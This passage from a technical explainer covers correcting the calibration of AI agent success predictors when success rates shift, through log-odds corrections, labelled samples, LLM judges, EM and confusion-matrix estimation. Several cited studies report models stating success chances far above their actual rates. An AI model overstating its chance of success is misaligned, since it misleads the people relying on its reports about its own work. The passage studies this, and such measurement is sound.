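|---|---|---|---|
| Single-domain transfer, knowledge | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
| Single-domain transfer, reasoning | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| Pooled, all 48 features | 0.128 | 0.250 | 0.636 |
| Pooled, reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| Trained directly on GAIA, reduced | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The single-domain predictors use all 48 features, so the fairest comparison is between their calibration error of about 0.26 and the pooled predictor's 0.128. Pooling halves the error but improves the ranking only slightly. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictor has learned patterns of uncertainty that hold across tasks.

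Pooling benchmarks with different success rates could produce much the same result. By the estimates above, about two thirds of the pooled runs succeeded. GAIA's success rate appears to be between a third and two thirds, so it is probably closer to the pooled rate than to the rates of 80% or more in several single benchmarks. The pooled predictor would then make smaller errors on GAIA even if it had learned nothing new about what failure looks like.

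Pooling may also let the predictor distinguish hard benchmarks from easier ones. On the pooled data, the full set of features had an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.617 to 0.788 on the seven benchmarks separately. The five length features alone reached 0.783. A predictor can get a high pooled AUROC by giving low scores to all runs that look like HLE.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) gives an example with two coding tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that knows only these rates has an AUROC of 0.900 over all 20 runs, but 0.500 within each task, which is no better than chance. It can therefore help decide which task to attempt, but not which attempts at a given task to stop.

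The evidence that pooling helps by mixing base rates is suggestive at best. Among predictors trained on a single benchmark, ECE on GAIA ranged from 0.134 (trained on GPQA) to 0.327 (trained on SimpleQA), so the best was almost as good as the pooled predictor. GPQA's moderate success rate fits the base-rate explanation, but the predictor trained on StrategyQA, which has an estimated success rate of 83%, did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.139. A direct test would resample the seven benchmarks to have the same success rate, then check whether pooling still helped.

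The advantage over direct training is also too small to rely on. With only 165 GAIA runs, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would typically have an ECE of 0.07 to 0.09.

### Why stated confidence is a different case

Stated confidence has no source environment because nobody fitted it to a set of runs with a known success rate. This leaves no old base rate to put into the formula for r, but stated confidence can still be much too high.

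Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each model attempted the tasks, and a separate agent using the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt and again after it, when the agent could read the patch but not run the tests. In a variant of the second estimate, they told the agent to look for bugs first.

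| Model | Actual success | Predicted before (AUROC) | Predicted after (AUROC) | Predicted after looking for bugs (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average prediction is far above the actual success rate, and the gap is much too large to be noise. The predictions are also weak at separating successes from failures, though the AUROC figures are imprecise because there are so few successes. For GPT's predictions before the attempt, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

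GPT's error behaves like the shift described earlier. Looking for bugs lowered its estimates almost equally on successful and failed runs, by 11 and 12 points. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the ordinary review to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But with an AUROC of only 0.58, the scaled predictions must nearly all be close to 35%.

Stated confidence doesn't seem to reflect a single base rate, such as one the model picked up in training. Gemini's average prediction was 99%, 77% or 62%, depending on when and how Kaddour and colleagues asked, although the tasks and the actual success rate were the same each time.

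Models can also be overconfident when tasks are not unusually hard. In one experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families predicted their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. All of them overestimated their success rate.

Another experiment offered each model nine work contracts in turn, chosen so that it had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. The model could accept or decline, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The record of earlier contracts stayed in the prompt, so a model could see how often it had failed at the ones it accepted. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average predicted chance of success was above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, which raised its profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly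 changed and made almost nothing.

### How stated confidence changes on a harder benchmark

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of difficulty. It tested the same three models on two sets of command-line tasks, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success five times before starting the task. The study compared the average estimate with the success rate over repeated attempts, up to 32 per task. The predicted rates below are the actual rates plus the reported overconfidence.

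| Model | TBLite: actual | TBLite: predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% | 13, then 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% | 22, then 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% | 38, then 41 |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, by roughly 80 to 90% as much as their success rates fell. Tmax-9B was overconfident by 22 points on the easier benchmark, and this gap grew by two points on the harder one. It would have grown to about 46 points if the model had kept predicting 77%. With around 100 tasks in each set, increases of two or three points could be chance, although overconfidence increased for all three models.

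Most of the overconfidence was therefore already present on the easier benchmark. The averages also hide large errors on individual tasks. Suvarna and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success on one Terminal-Bench task. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Difficulty seems to matter more in some other tests. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares twelve language models on standard and hard tasks. Every model had a wider gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the hard tasks. The GPT model's gap grew from 11 to 37 points, and the Claude model went from slight underconfidence to 20 points of overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern and links it to the hard-easy effect in human judgement, in which confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

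A label-shift correction doesn't describe this pattern well, because the models adjust their estimates by an amount that varies between models and tests. The success rate still affects calibration error, especially when a model's confidence barely varies. Before starting tasks on SWE-bench Pro, Gemini predicted a 99% chance of success on average, but it succeeded on only 22%, and its ECE of 0.77 is the difference between the two. The same predictions would look almost perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where nearly every run succeeded.

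A developer who fits a correction to stated confidence needs to keep the prompt and the timing of the estimate fixed. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the run, Claude Opus 4.5 was 31 points overconfident a quarter of the way through and 10 points underconfident at three quarters. Its confidence fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked on SWE-bench Verified. In that study the working agent estimated its own chances after each tool call, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent look for signs of trouble in the partial run. A downward correction fitted early in Claude Opus 4.5's runs would have made its later estimates worse, even with no change in the success rate.

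## Correcting predictions when the new success rate is known or some runs are labelled

A developer who knows the success rate in a new environment can correct every prediction by adding the same number to its log-odds. If they don't know the rate, they can estimate it by labelling a few dozen runs, which means checking whether each one succeeded. With more labels, they can also fix errors that have other causes.

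### Correcting with a known success rate

The correction has three steps:

1. Convert the old prediction p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. Add ln r, where r is the odds of success in the target environment divided by the odds in the source environment.
3. Convert the result L back to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

In the earlier example, the success rate falls from 80% to 20%, so ln r is −2.77.

| | Old prediction | Old log-odds | New log-odds | Corrected prediction | Actual success rate |
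|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged run | 0.914 | 2.37 | −0.41 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Unflagged run | 0.533 | 0.13 | −2.64 | 0.067 | 6.7% |

The corrected predictions match the actual success rates, so the ECE falls from 0.49 to 0.

The source rate in the formula is the share of successes in the data used to fit the predictor's probabilities, so it is 50% if the developer trained on equal numbers of successes and failures. *A clinical prediction model for predicting the surgical site infection* corrects a model built on a balanced sample. The real infection rate was about 8%, and the log-odds of 50% are 0, so the correction was the log-odds of 8%, or −2.44.

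The target rate has to come from the agent and tasks that the predictor will score. A developer who used Claude Fable's 95% on SWE-bench Verified as the target rate for private company code, where the score was 38.8%, would make the predicted odds of success 30 times too high.

### Success rates per run and per step

A developer can train a model to predict the outcome of unfinished runs by using each step as a training example, labelled with the final outcome of its run. Long runs then count for more than short ones because they have more steps. Since failed runs are often longer, the share of steps labelled as successes can be much lower than the share of runs that succeed.

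Suppose 20 runs succeed after 10 steps each and 80 fail after 50 steps each. The success rate is 20% per run. But only 200 of the 4,200 steps belong to successful runs, so the rate per step is 4.8%.

Both success rates in the formula must be measured per run, or both per step. For example, if 80% of runs succeed in the source environment but failed runs are five times as long as successful ones, only about 44% of steps belong to successful runs. If 20% of runs succeed in the target environment and average run lengths stay the same for successes and failures, that share falls to about 4.8%. Using either the two rates per run or the two rates per step gives r = 0.0625, which corrects a prediction of 0.80 to 0.20. A developer who combines the source rate per step with the target rate per run gets r = 0.31, which wrongly changes the prediction to 0.56.

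The unit also matters if run lengths change. If failures in the target environment take 100 steps instead of 50, r is halved when the developer counts steps but stays the same when they count runs. The right unit is the one on which they trained the predictor.

### How many runs to label

If the developer labels n randomly chosen runs, the standard error of the estimated success rate t is √(t(1 − t)/n). The table shows how this error affects the prediction for a flagged run when the true success rate is 20% and the correct prediction is therefore 0.40. The last column uses the stopping example from earlier, in which the developer continues a run only if its prediction is above 0.5.

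| Labelled runs | Standard error | Corrected prediction, within one standard error | Chance of wrongly continuing flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 points | 0.27 to 0.51 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 0.31 to 0.48 | 11% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.34 to 0.46 | 3% |

Even 25 labels give a far better prediction than the original 0.914. The closer the correct prediction is to the threshold for accepting runs unchecked, the more labels the developer needs. With the threshold at 0.7, 25 labels lead to the wrong decision less than 1% of the time.

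These figures assume a random sample of all runs. If the developer labels only the flagged runs, they will measure a success rate of 40% instead of 20%. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so ten attempts at each of five tasks are less informative than one attempt at each of 50.

Small samples can also contain no successes. The estimated rate and r are then both zero, so every corrected prediction is zero, however good the run looks. This is likely in hard environments. At a true rate of 2.1%, which was GPT-5.5's score on the legal benchmark, a sample of 25 runs has a 59% chance of containing no successes. Such a sample is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

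Shrinkage solves this by combining the sample with a prior guess. The developer treats the guess as a number of imaginary runs and adds them to the real ones:

estimated rate = (successes + m × guess)/(n + m),

where m is the number of imaginary runs. With a guess of 30% worth ten runs, 25 real failures give 3/35, or 8.6%. A flagged run then gets a prediction of 0.20 instead of zero. Sipka and colleagues use a version of this idea for many classes, with a Dirichlet distribution as the prior. The guess should have little weight if it comes from the source environment, because it pulls the estimate back towards the old rate.

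### When a language model supplies the labels

Checking runs by hand is expensive, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Suppose the judge is right about 95% of successes and 95% of failures, and the true success rate is 10%. The judge passes 9.5% of all runs correctly and another 4.5% by mistake, so the measured success rate is 14%. Using 14% in the correction gives a flagged run a prediction of 0.30, when it should be 0.23.

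*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. In this example, it overstates rates below 50% and understates rates above 50%. Success rates therefore look more similar across environments than they are, and a correction based on the judge's rates will usually be too small.

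If the judge's error rates are known, the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978, removes this bias:

true rate = (reported rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here q₁ is the share of successes that the judge labels correctly, and q₀ is the share of failures that it labels correctly. In the example, the formula gives (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 0.10.

The developer needs to know q₀ and q₁ separately, not just how often the judge agrees with humans. The judge used by Zhang and colleagues agreed with experts up to 95% of the time. With 95% agreement and a true success rate of 10%, the reported rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, depending on which runs the judge gets wrong.

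Measuring q₀ and q₁ takes human labels, so using a judge may save little labelling. Suppose people label 100 runs, of which 90 failed and 10 succeeded. Estimating the success rate directly from those labels gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Using them to measure the judge's errors, then having the judge label an unlimited number of runs, reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, according to the variance formula in Lee and colleagues. Reusing q₀ and q₁ in other environments saves more labelling. This is valid if the judge's errors depend only on whether a run succeeded, which is the label shift assumption applied to the judge.

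This assumption can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to the same biology questions. The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. The formula divides any error in the reported rate by this number, so the error grows almost threefold for Qwen and elevenfold for Gemma. In one biology comparison, reusing one model's error rates for the other gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. The formula doesn't work at all when the denominator is zero, as it is for a judge that guesses at random (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026).

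Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ was more stable. It takes the success rate in a human-labelled sample of the agent's own runs, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's success rates on all runs and on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues warn that such methods can be biased if the labelled runs come from a different environment, so the developer needs some human labels from each environment.

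The Rogan-Gladen formula can also give impossible answers, such as −2.2% when the 95% judge reports a success rate of 3%. The developer can set this to zero, but then r is also zero and they need shrinkage again. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a related problem with a judge that detected only about a fifth of the problem patterns in conversations with transaction agents. When such a judge reports no problems, only human labels, not the formula, can show how many it missed. The paper also presents its correction as only a rough illustration, because it measured the judge's detection rate per pattern but the reported rate per conversation turn.

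### What each recalibration method can change

The developer can use labelled runs both to estimate the success rate and to fit a function that converts old predictions into new ones. In the table, L is the log-odds of the old prediction.

| Method | New log-odds | Numbers to fit | Can it move predictions across 0.5? | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-rate correction | L + ln r | None | Yes | None |
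| Intercept only | L + a | 1 | Yes | None |
| Temperature scaling | L/T | 1 | No | None |
| Platt scaling | a + bL | 2 | Yes | None if b is positive |
| Isotonic regression | Any function that never decreases as L rises | Many | Yes | Can create ties |

Fitting an intercept means choosing its value, a, so that the average new prediction equals the success rate among the labelled runs. Under label shift, a will be close to ln r. If the old predictions were already right on average, a will be close to zero, even if the success rate has changed. This makes a fitted intercept safer than the formula when something besides the success rate may have changed. For the predictor moved from MMLU-Pro to HLE, where the formula lowers predictions too much, a fitted intercept would have brought the average prediction to about 0.10, close to the actual success rate.

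Temperature scaling helps when predictions are too extreme in both directions, but it can't move a prediction from one side of 0.5 to the other. Zhang and colleagues applied it to average token probabilities from the last step of each HLE run, and the ECE fell from 0.686 to 0.436. If about 10% of runs succeeded, this means the average score fell only from roughly 0.79 to 0.54. At that success rate, even a temperature high enough to bring every prediction to 0.5 would leave an ECE of about 0.40. Temperature scaling worked much better on GPQA because the success rate was closer to 50%. Alexandari and colleagues fix the problem by adding a constant for each class to temperature scaling. With only two outcomes, this is equivalent to Platt scaling.

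Platt scaling can correct both the average and the spread of the predictions. A slope b below 1 makes extreme predictions less extreme, which helps if the predictor has overfitted its training data. Isotonic regression can also correct more complicated errors, such as a predictor that is accurate below 0.6 but overconfident above it, but it fits noise when there are few labels. It gives a probability of exactly zero to every labelled run that scored below the lowest-scoring success, so it has the same problem with zeros as a small sample.

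To move a badly ranked run above a better-ranked one, the developer has to retrain the predictor or give it new evidence.

Errors in the labels affect these fits too. The 95% judge labels 5% of failed runs as successes, so the fitted predictions can't go much below 0.05, even for runs that are certain to fail. If the judge's errors don't depend on the evidence, applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to each fitted prediction removes this distortion.

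### The intercept update in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because a disease can be much more common in one hospital than in another. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* takes a model from a group where 45.6% of men had significant cancer and adjusts it for one where 24.5% did. It subtracts the log-odds of the first rate and adds those of the second, as in the known-rate correction. The study warns that this adjustment relies on assumptions about the two populations that may not hold.

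Other medical studies fitted the intercept to patients with known outcomes, so their results provide a test of the formula. The first three rows below come from *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017), and the last comes from *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019). The values of ln r are calculated from the rounded rates.

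| Predicted outcome | Original rate | New rate | ln r | Fitted intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing prostate cancer | 20% | 49% | +1.35 | +2.58 |
| Death after brain injury | 24% | 34% | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| Serious infection in children with fever | 13% | 11% | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Blocked coronary arteries | 31% | 44% | +0.56 | −1.04 |

The formula was accurate only for the children with fever, whose old and new data came from the same hospital. For prostate cancer, it would have made about half the necessary correction. For brain injury, the predictions were already right on average, and the formula would have made them worse. The heart model's predictions needed to be lower, but the formula would have raised them because the disease was more common among the new patients. These cases show that a known success rate is a poor substitute for labelled runs when the populations differ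 in other ways. The studies chose them as illustrations, so they aren't evidence of how often the formula fails.

Vergouwe and colleagues also show why a simple update is better when the sample is small. In the prostate example, the slope was 1.01, which is almost perfect, so only the intercept needed changing. When they refitted all the model's weights on the first 100 patients, the result was overfitted, with a slope of 0.76 after correcting for optimism. Their procedure uses a series of statistical tests to choose between keeping the model, changing the intercept, changing the slope as well, and refitting everything. In the brain-injury example, the slope was 1.25, but the test for recalibration needed about 660 patients to detect a problem.

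Labelled agent runs are usually scarce, so a developer should normally start by updating only the intercept. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found that this worked consistently across time periods and regions. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for drawing a full calibration curve. At a success rate of 20%, a developer would have to label about 1,000 runs to find 200 successes.

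### When to estimate the rate again

Changing an agent's model or scaffold can change its success rate, even on the same tasks, as well as other aspects of calibration. When Zhang and colleagues compared six models on SimpleQA, GPT-4o's raw scores ranked runs best but were noticeably worse calibrated than GPT-4.1's. Someone switching between these two models would need new labels even if both succeeded equally often. The same applies after a change to the step limit, the tools, the mix of tasks or the rules for scoring success.

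A small labelled sample can show whether the old correction still works. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose labelling some outputs from each new version and checking whether the average difference between outcome and prediction is zero. They fitted a correction to one chatbot and tested it on four others. It worked for a copy of the original, a premium version and one with a different prompt, but failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, whose actual scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted.

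With 50 labelled runs in the 20% environment, the average difference has a standard error of about five percentage points, so this check reliably detects only large changes. It can also miss errors that cancel out. In the brain-injury example, the average prediction was right, but the model overstated low risks and understated high ones.

If the check fails, the developer should look for the cause before refitting. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two hospitals that grade tumours differently. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first one's grading method, recalibrating the model for the second hospital will make its predictions worse after the change. Similarly, if an agent's success rate has dropped because a search tool is broken, a correction fitted now will make the predictions too low once the tool is repaired.

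## Estimating the new success rate without labels

A developer who starts using an agent in a new environment soon has many finished runs but often doesn't know which succeeded. The predictor's outputs on these runs still contain information about the success rate. In the earlier example, the automatic check flags 70% of runs as good in the source environment and 40% in the target. Under label shift, this drop must come from a lower success rate.

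The average prediction falls only to 0.69, so it is a poor estimate of the true new rate of 0.20. Expectation-maximization (EM) and the confusion-matrix method can both recover the true rate from the same data, but they rely heavily on the assumption of label shift and need far more runs than hand labelling does.

### The EM algorithm

EM is a general statistical technique for data with missing values. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues applied it to this problem by treating the unknown outcomes as the missing values. For a success predictor, it works as follows:

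1. Take the source base rate s as the first estimate t of the target rate.
2. Correct every old prediction as if t were the true target rate, by multiplying its odds by the factor r for a move from s to t.
3. Average the corrected predictions over all target runs. This average is the new t.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until t stops changing.

The table applies this to 100 target runs, of which the check flags 40.

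| Round | Rate assumed | Flagged runs | Unflagged runs | Average (new rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.914 | 0.533 | 0.686 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 0.853 | 0.384 | 0.572 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 0.781 | 0.276 | 0.478 |
| 4 | 0.478 | 0.709 | 0.207 | 0.408 |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.648 | 0.165 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 0.260 | 0.483 | 0.091 | 0.248 |
| 20 | 0.208 | 0.412 | 0.070 | 0.207 |
| Limit | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.067 | 0.200 |

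In the first round r is 1, so the predictions don't change. Their average is 0.686, which is lower than the assumed rate of 0.80. The second round therefore uses 0.686 as the assumed rate, which lowers every prediction and their average. The estimate settles at 0.20, where the average of the corrected predictions equals the assumed rate. The predictions are then 0.40 and 0.067, the same as if the developer had known the new rate from the start.

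The estimate can converge slowly. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds on simulated data that their neural network classified about 90% correctly. Five rounds here would give an estimate of 0.36. Near the end, each round removes only a sixth of the remaining error, so a small change between rounds doesn't mean the estimate is close to its final value. Iqbal and colleagues stopped only when no estimate changed by more than one in a million.

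All the runs must come from the environment whose success rate the developer wants to estimate. If the predictor gives a new probability after every step, the developer should use only one prediction per run, because steps from the same run share an outcome and so are not independent evidence.

### Why the result is the most likely rate

The likelihood of a rate t is the probability of the observed evidence if t were the true rate. For a run with old prediction p, that probability is proportional to

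t × p/s + (1 − t) × (1 − p)/(1 − s).

By Bayes' rule, p/s is how common the run's evidence is among successful source runs, divided by how common it is among all source runs. (1 − p)/(1 − s) is the same ratio for failures. The likelihood is the product of the whole expression over all the target runs, and each round of EM raises the likelihood until it reaches a maximum.

In the example, if the success rate is t, the check should flag a share 0.3 + 0.5t of runs. At t = 0.20 this is 40%, the share the developer observed. At t = 0.80 it is 70%, and the observed flags would be about 200 million times less likely than at t = 0.20.

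Alexandari and colleagues proved that EM can't stop at a local maximum lower than the highest one, as Saerens and colleagues had warned it might. The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of t. Each of these is concave, so their sum is too, and a concave function has no lower peaks. With two outcomes, the maximum is also unique unless every target run has a prediction equal to s. In that case, every rate gives the same likelihood, and EM stays at its starting point.

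A unique maximum can still give the wrong success rate. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved that the estimate approaches the true rate as the number of runs grows if label shift holds, the predictor is calibrated in the source environment, and its average prediction differs between successes and failures.

The developer can also use the likelihood to test whether the success rate has changed. They divide the likelihood at the new rate by the likelihood at the old rate, take the logarithm, and double it. With two outcomes, a value above 6.6 is significant at the 1% level, and the example gives 38. Saerens and colleagues tried this test on samples of 1,000 cases. It detected every changed rate in all ten repetitions and gave no false alarms when the rate was unchanged. They recommend correcting the predictions only when the test is significant,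 because unnecessary corrections slightly reduced accuracy. With 100 runs in this example, a fall from 80% to 60% would typically give a value of about 4.5, so the test could easily miss it.

### Calculating the rate in one step

The confusion-matrix method needs no loop. A confusion matrix records how often a predictor gives each answer for successes and for failures, which the developer measures on labelled source runs. Here the check flags 80% of successes and 30% of failures. If it flags 40% of target runs, then

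t = (0.40 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20.

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula again, with the success predictor in place of the judge. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, trace the idea to epidemiology in the 1960s. They prove that it works even if the predictor is biased or uncalibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible. With two outcomes, the predictor only has to flag successes and failures at different rates.

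If the predictor gives probabilities instead of flags, the developer can compare their averages. In the source environment, the old predictions average 0.838 among successes and 0.648 among failures. In the target, they average 0.686 overall, so t = (0.686 − 0.648)/(0.838 − 0.648) = 0.20, as before.

EM and the confusion matrix agree here because the predictor has only two possible values. With more values, turning predictions into flags loses information, since runs scored 0.71 and 0.99 may both count as "good". Garg and colleagues tested whether this loss explains why EM usually does better. When they ran EM on predictions simplified this way, it did about as well as the confusion-matrix method. With the full predictions, calibrated first, its mean squared error could be two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

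*A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (Chow, 2022) developed an estimator with the smallest possible large-sample variance in a family that includes both methods. Its advantage was largest when target examples far outnumbered training examples. Agent developers often have a few hundred labelled runs from one environment and thousands of unlabelled runs from another.

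### How many labels the unlabelled runs are worth

An unlabelled run gives less information about the success rate than a labelled one, and how much less depends on the predictor. In the confusion-matrix formula, the standard error of the estimated success rate t is the standard error of the flagged share divided by the difference between the two flag rates. With 100 runs and a true success rate of 20%, the flagged share has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Dividing this by a flag-rate difference of 0.5 gives a standard error of 9.8 points for the success rate.

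The table compares three checks at this success rate. It assumes that the developer knows exactly how often each check flags successes and failures.

| Flags successes / failures | AUROC | Standard error, 100 unlabelled runs | Labelled runs with the same error | Unlabelled runs needed to match 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.90 | 5.5 points | 53 | 190 |
| 80% / 30% | 0.75 | 9.8 points | 17 | 600 |
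| 65% / 35% | 0.65 | 16.4 points | 6 | 1,680 |

Many agent predictors are near the bottom of this range. The token-probability predictors trained directly on HLE and GAIA had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.69. At that level, labelling six runs by hand gives about as much information about the success rate as running EM on 100 unlabelled ones.

The uncertainty in the estimated success rate carries over to the corrected predictions. With the 80%/30% check, the correct prediction for a flagged run is 0.40, but an estimated rate one standard error too low or too high gives 0.23 or 0.53. With the 65%/35% check, the correct prediction is 0.32, and an estimate one standard error off gives 0.06 or 0.52.

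A weak check can also produce an estimate of zero. The 65%/35% check flags 35% of runs on average even if they all fail, so if it flags 35 or fewer of the 100 runs, the most likely success rate is zero. This happens about 13% of the time when the true rate is 20%. The developer then needs the shrinkage described earlier, which they can apply in EM by adding the imaginary runs to the average in every round.

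The developer has to estimate the two flag rates from source runs, which adds another source of error. Suppose they have 200 labelled source runs, of which 160 succeeded and 40 failed. The 30% flag rate measured on the 40 failures has a standard error of about 7 points. That error alone would give the estimated target success rate a standard error of about 12 points, however many target runs there are. Combining this with the 9.8 points from sampling 100 target runs gives a total standard error of about 15 points, which is no better than labelling seven target runs.

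The error bound in Lipton and colleagues shows the same pattern. The error from the source sample grows with the ratio of target to source class shares, and here the share of failures rises fourfold. A developer who expects to move to harder tasks should therefore collect extra failed runs in the source environment. Under label shift, the developer can deliberately oversample failures, because the flag rate among failures doesn't depend on how common failures are.

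### Why EM needs calibrated source predictions

The confusion matrix measures how the predictor behaves, whereas EM assumes that the predictor's probabilities are correct. Suppose the check still flags the same runs, but the predictor's probabilities are too high even in the source environment. It returns 0.95 instead of the correct 0.914 for flagged runs, and 0.65 instead of 0.533 for unflagged runs. Its average prediction there is 0.86, but only 80% of runs succeed.

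| Source predictions | Source rate used | Estimated target rate | Flagged run | Unflagged run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too optimistic | 0.80, from the outcomes | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Too optimistic | 0.86, the average prediction | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Recalibrated | 0.80, by either method | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Errors of 4 and 12 points in the source predictions lead to a 39-point error in the estimated rate. The confusion-matrix method would still give 0.20 because the flags haven't changed.

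Using the average prediction as the source rate removes much of the error. Alexandari and colleagues recommend it because it is the only choice that makes EM leave the rate unchanged when nothing has shifted. If the developer instead uses 0.80 and runs EM on the source environment, the estimate rises to 100%. Running EM on a large held-out set of source runs is therefore a useful check before deployment. If the estimate moves far from the true success rate, the predictions need recalibrating.

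Collecting more target runs doesn't remove the error that miscalibration causes. Garg and colleagues split the error of EM into a part that shrinks as the target sample grows and a part that depends on miscalibration. In a two-class example, they show that the second part is proportional to both the calibration error and the size of the shift. A miscalibrated predictor that gives good estimates after a small shift may therefore give poor ones after a large shift.

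However, EM can tolerate some inaccuracy. When Saerens and colleagues cut their neural network's training set from 1,000 examples to 100, its average error roughly doubled to about 0.20. At a true rate of 20%, the estimates still averaged between 22% and 27%. These averages over ten repetitions show that the bias was small, but not how far off a single estimate might be.

The usual remedy is bias-corrected temperature scaling, Alexandari and colleagues' version of temperature scaling with added constants, which they combined with EM. When the only outcomes are success and failure, bias-corrected temperature scaling is equivalent to Platt scaling. In the example above, the fitted slope is 0.96 and the constant is −0.46, so nearly all the correction comes from the constant.

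The full procedure is to fit this scaling on held-out source runs, average the calibrated predictions to get s, run EM on the target runs to estimate their success rate, and correct the predictions with that estimate. It needs labels only from the source environment.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) show how much the calibration step matters. They simulated changes in class frequencies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratios of new to old class frequencies, for their strongest shifts and 2,500 labelled validation images.

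| Calibration | Confusion matrix | EM | Incremental estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0053 | 0.0141 | 0.0126 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0050 | 0.0095 | 0.0076 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.0047 | 0.0032 | 0.0021 |

EM did much worse than the confusion matrix without calibration, but better than it with bias-corrected calibration. The incremental estimator, published in April 2026, did best after bias correction. It first estimates the class frequencies by counting the most likely classes of the highest-confidence predictions. It then takes the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the current estimate, and adds its most likely class to the counts. Finally, it corrects all the predictions again.

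This requires less calibration than EM because only the most likely class has to be right. But it assumes an accurate classifier that is confident about most cases, and success predictors are often neither. In the running example, both old predictions are above 0.5, so the method would count all 100 runs as successes and estimate a 100% success rate. Good results on photographs are therefore weak evidence that the method would work for agents.

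The two teams also disagree about how to calculate the source rate. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere found that EM did better with actual class counts than with average predictions when calibration was poor, whereas Alexandari and colleagues found the opposite. After good calibration the choice matters little, because both methods give nearly equal rates.

### A test on emotion labels

Most tests of EM resample one dataset to change the class frequencies, which guarantees label shift. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, tested EM on a more natural change. They trained classifiers separately on Reddit comments, film subtitles and other social media posts to detect anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Applying each classifier to the other two datasets gave 30 transfers, counting each emotion separately.

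Their results show that detectors can be miscalibrated and still rank texts similarly. Two fear detectors trained on different collections scored the same 2,765 texts with a rank correlation of 0.90, but one flagged 71% of the texts and the other flagged 8%.

Öhman and Koufakou measured excess Brier error, which is how much worse a transferred classifier's Brier score is than that of one trained on the target collection. They applied the same type of correction to both classifiers before comparing them.

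| Correction | Information used from the target collection | Average excess Brier error |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.112 |
| Base-rate correction | Share of positive labels | 0.055 |
| EM | Unlabelled texts | 0.122 |
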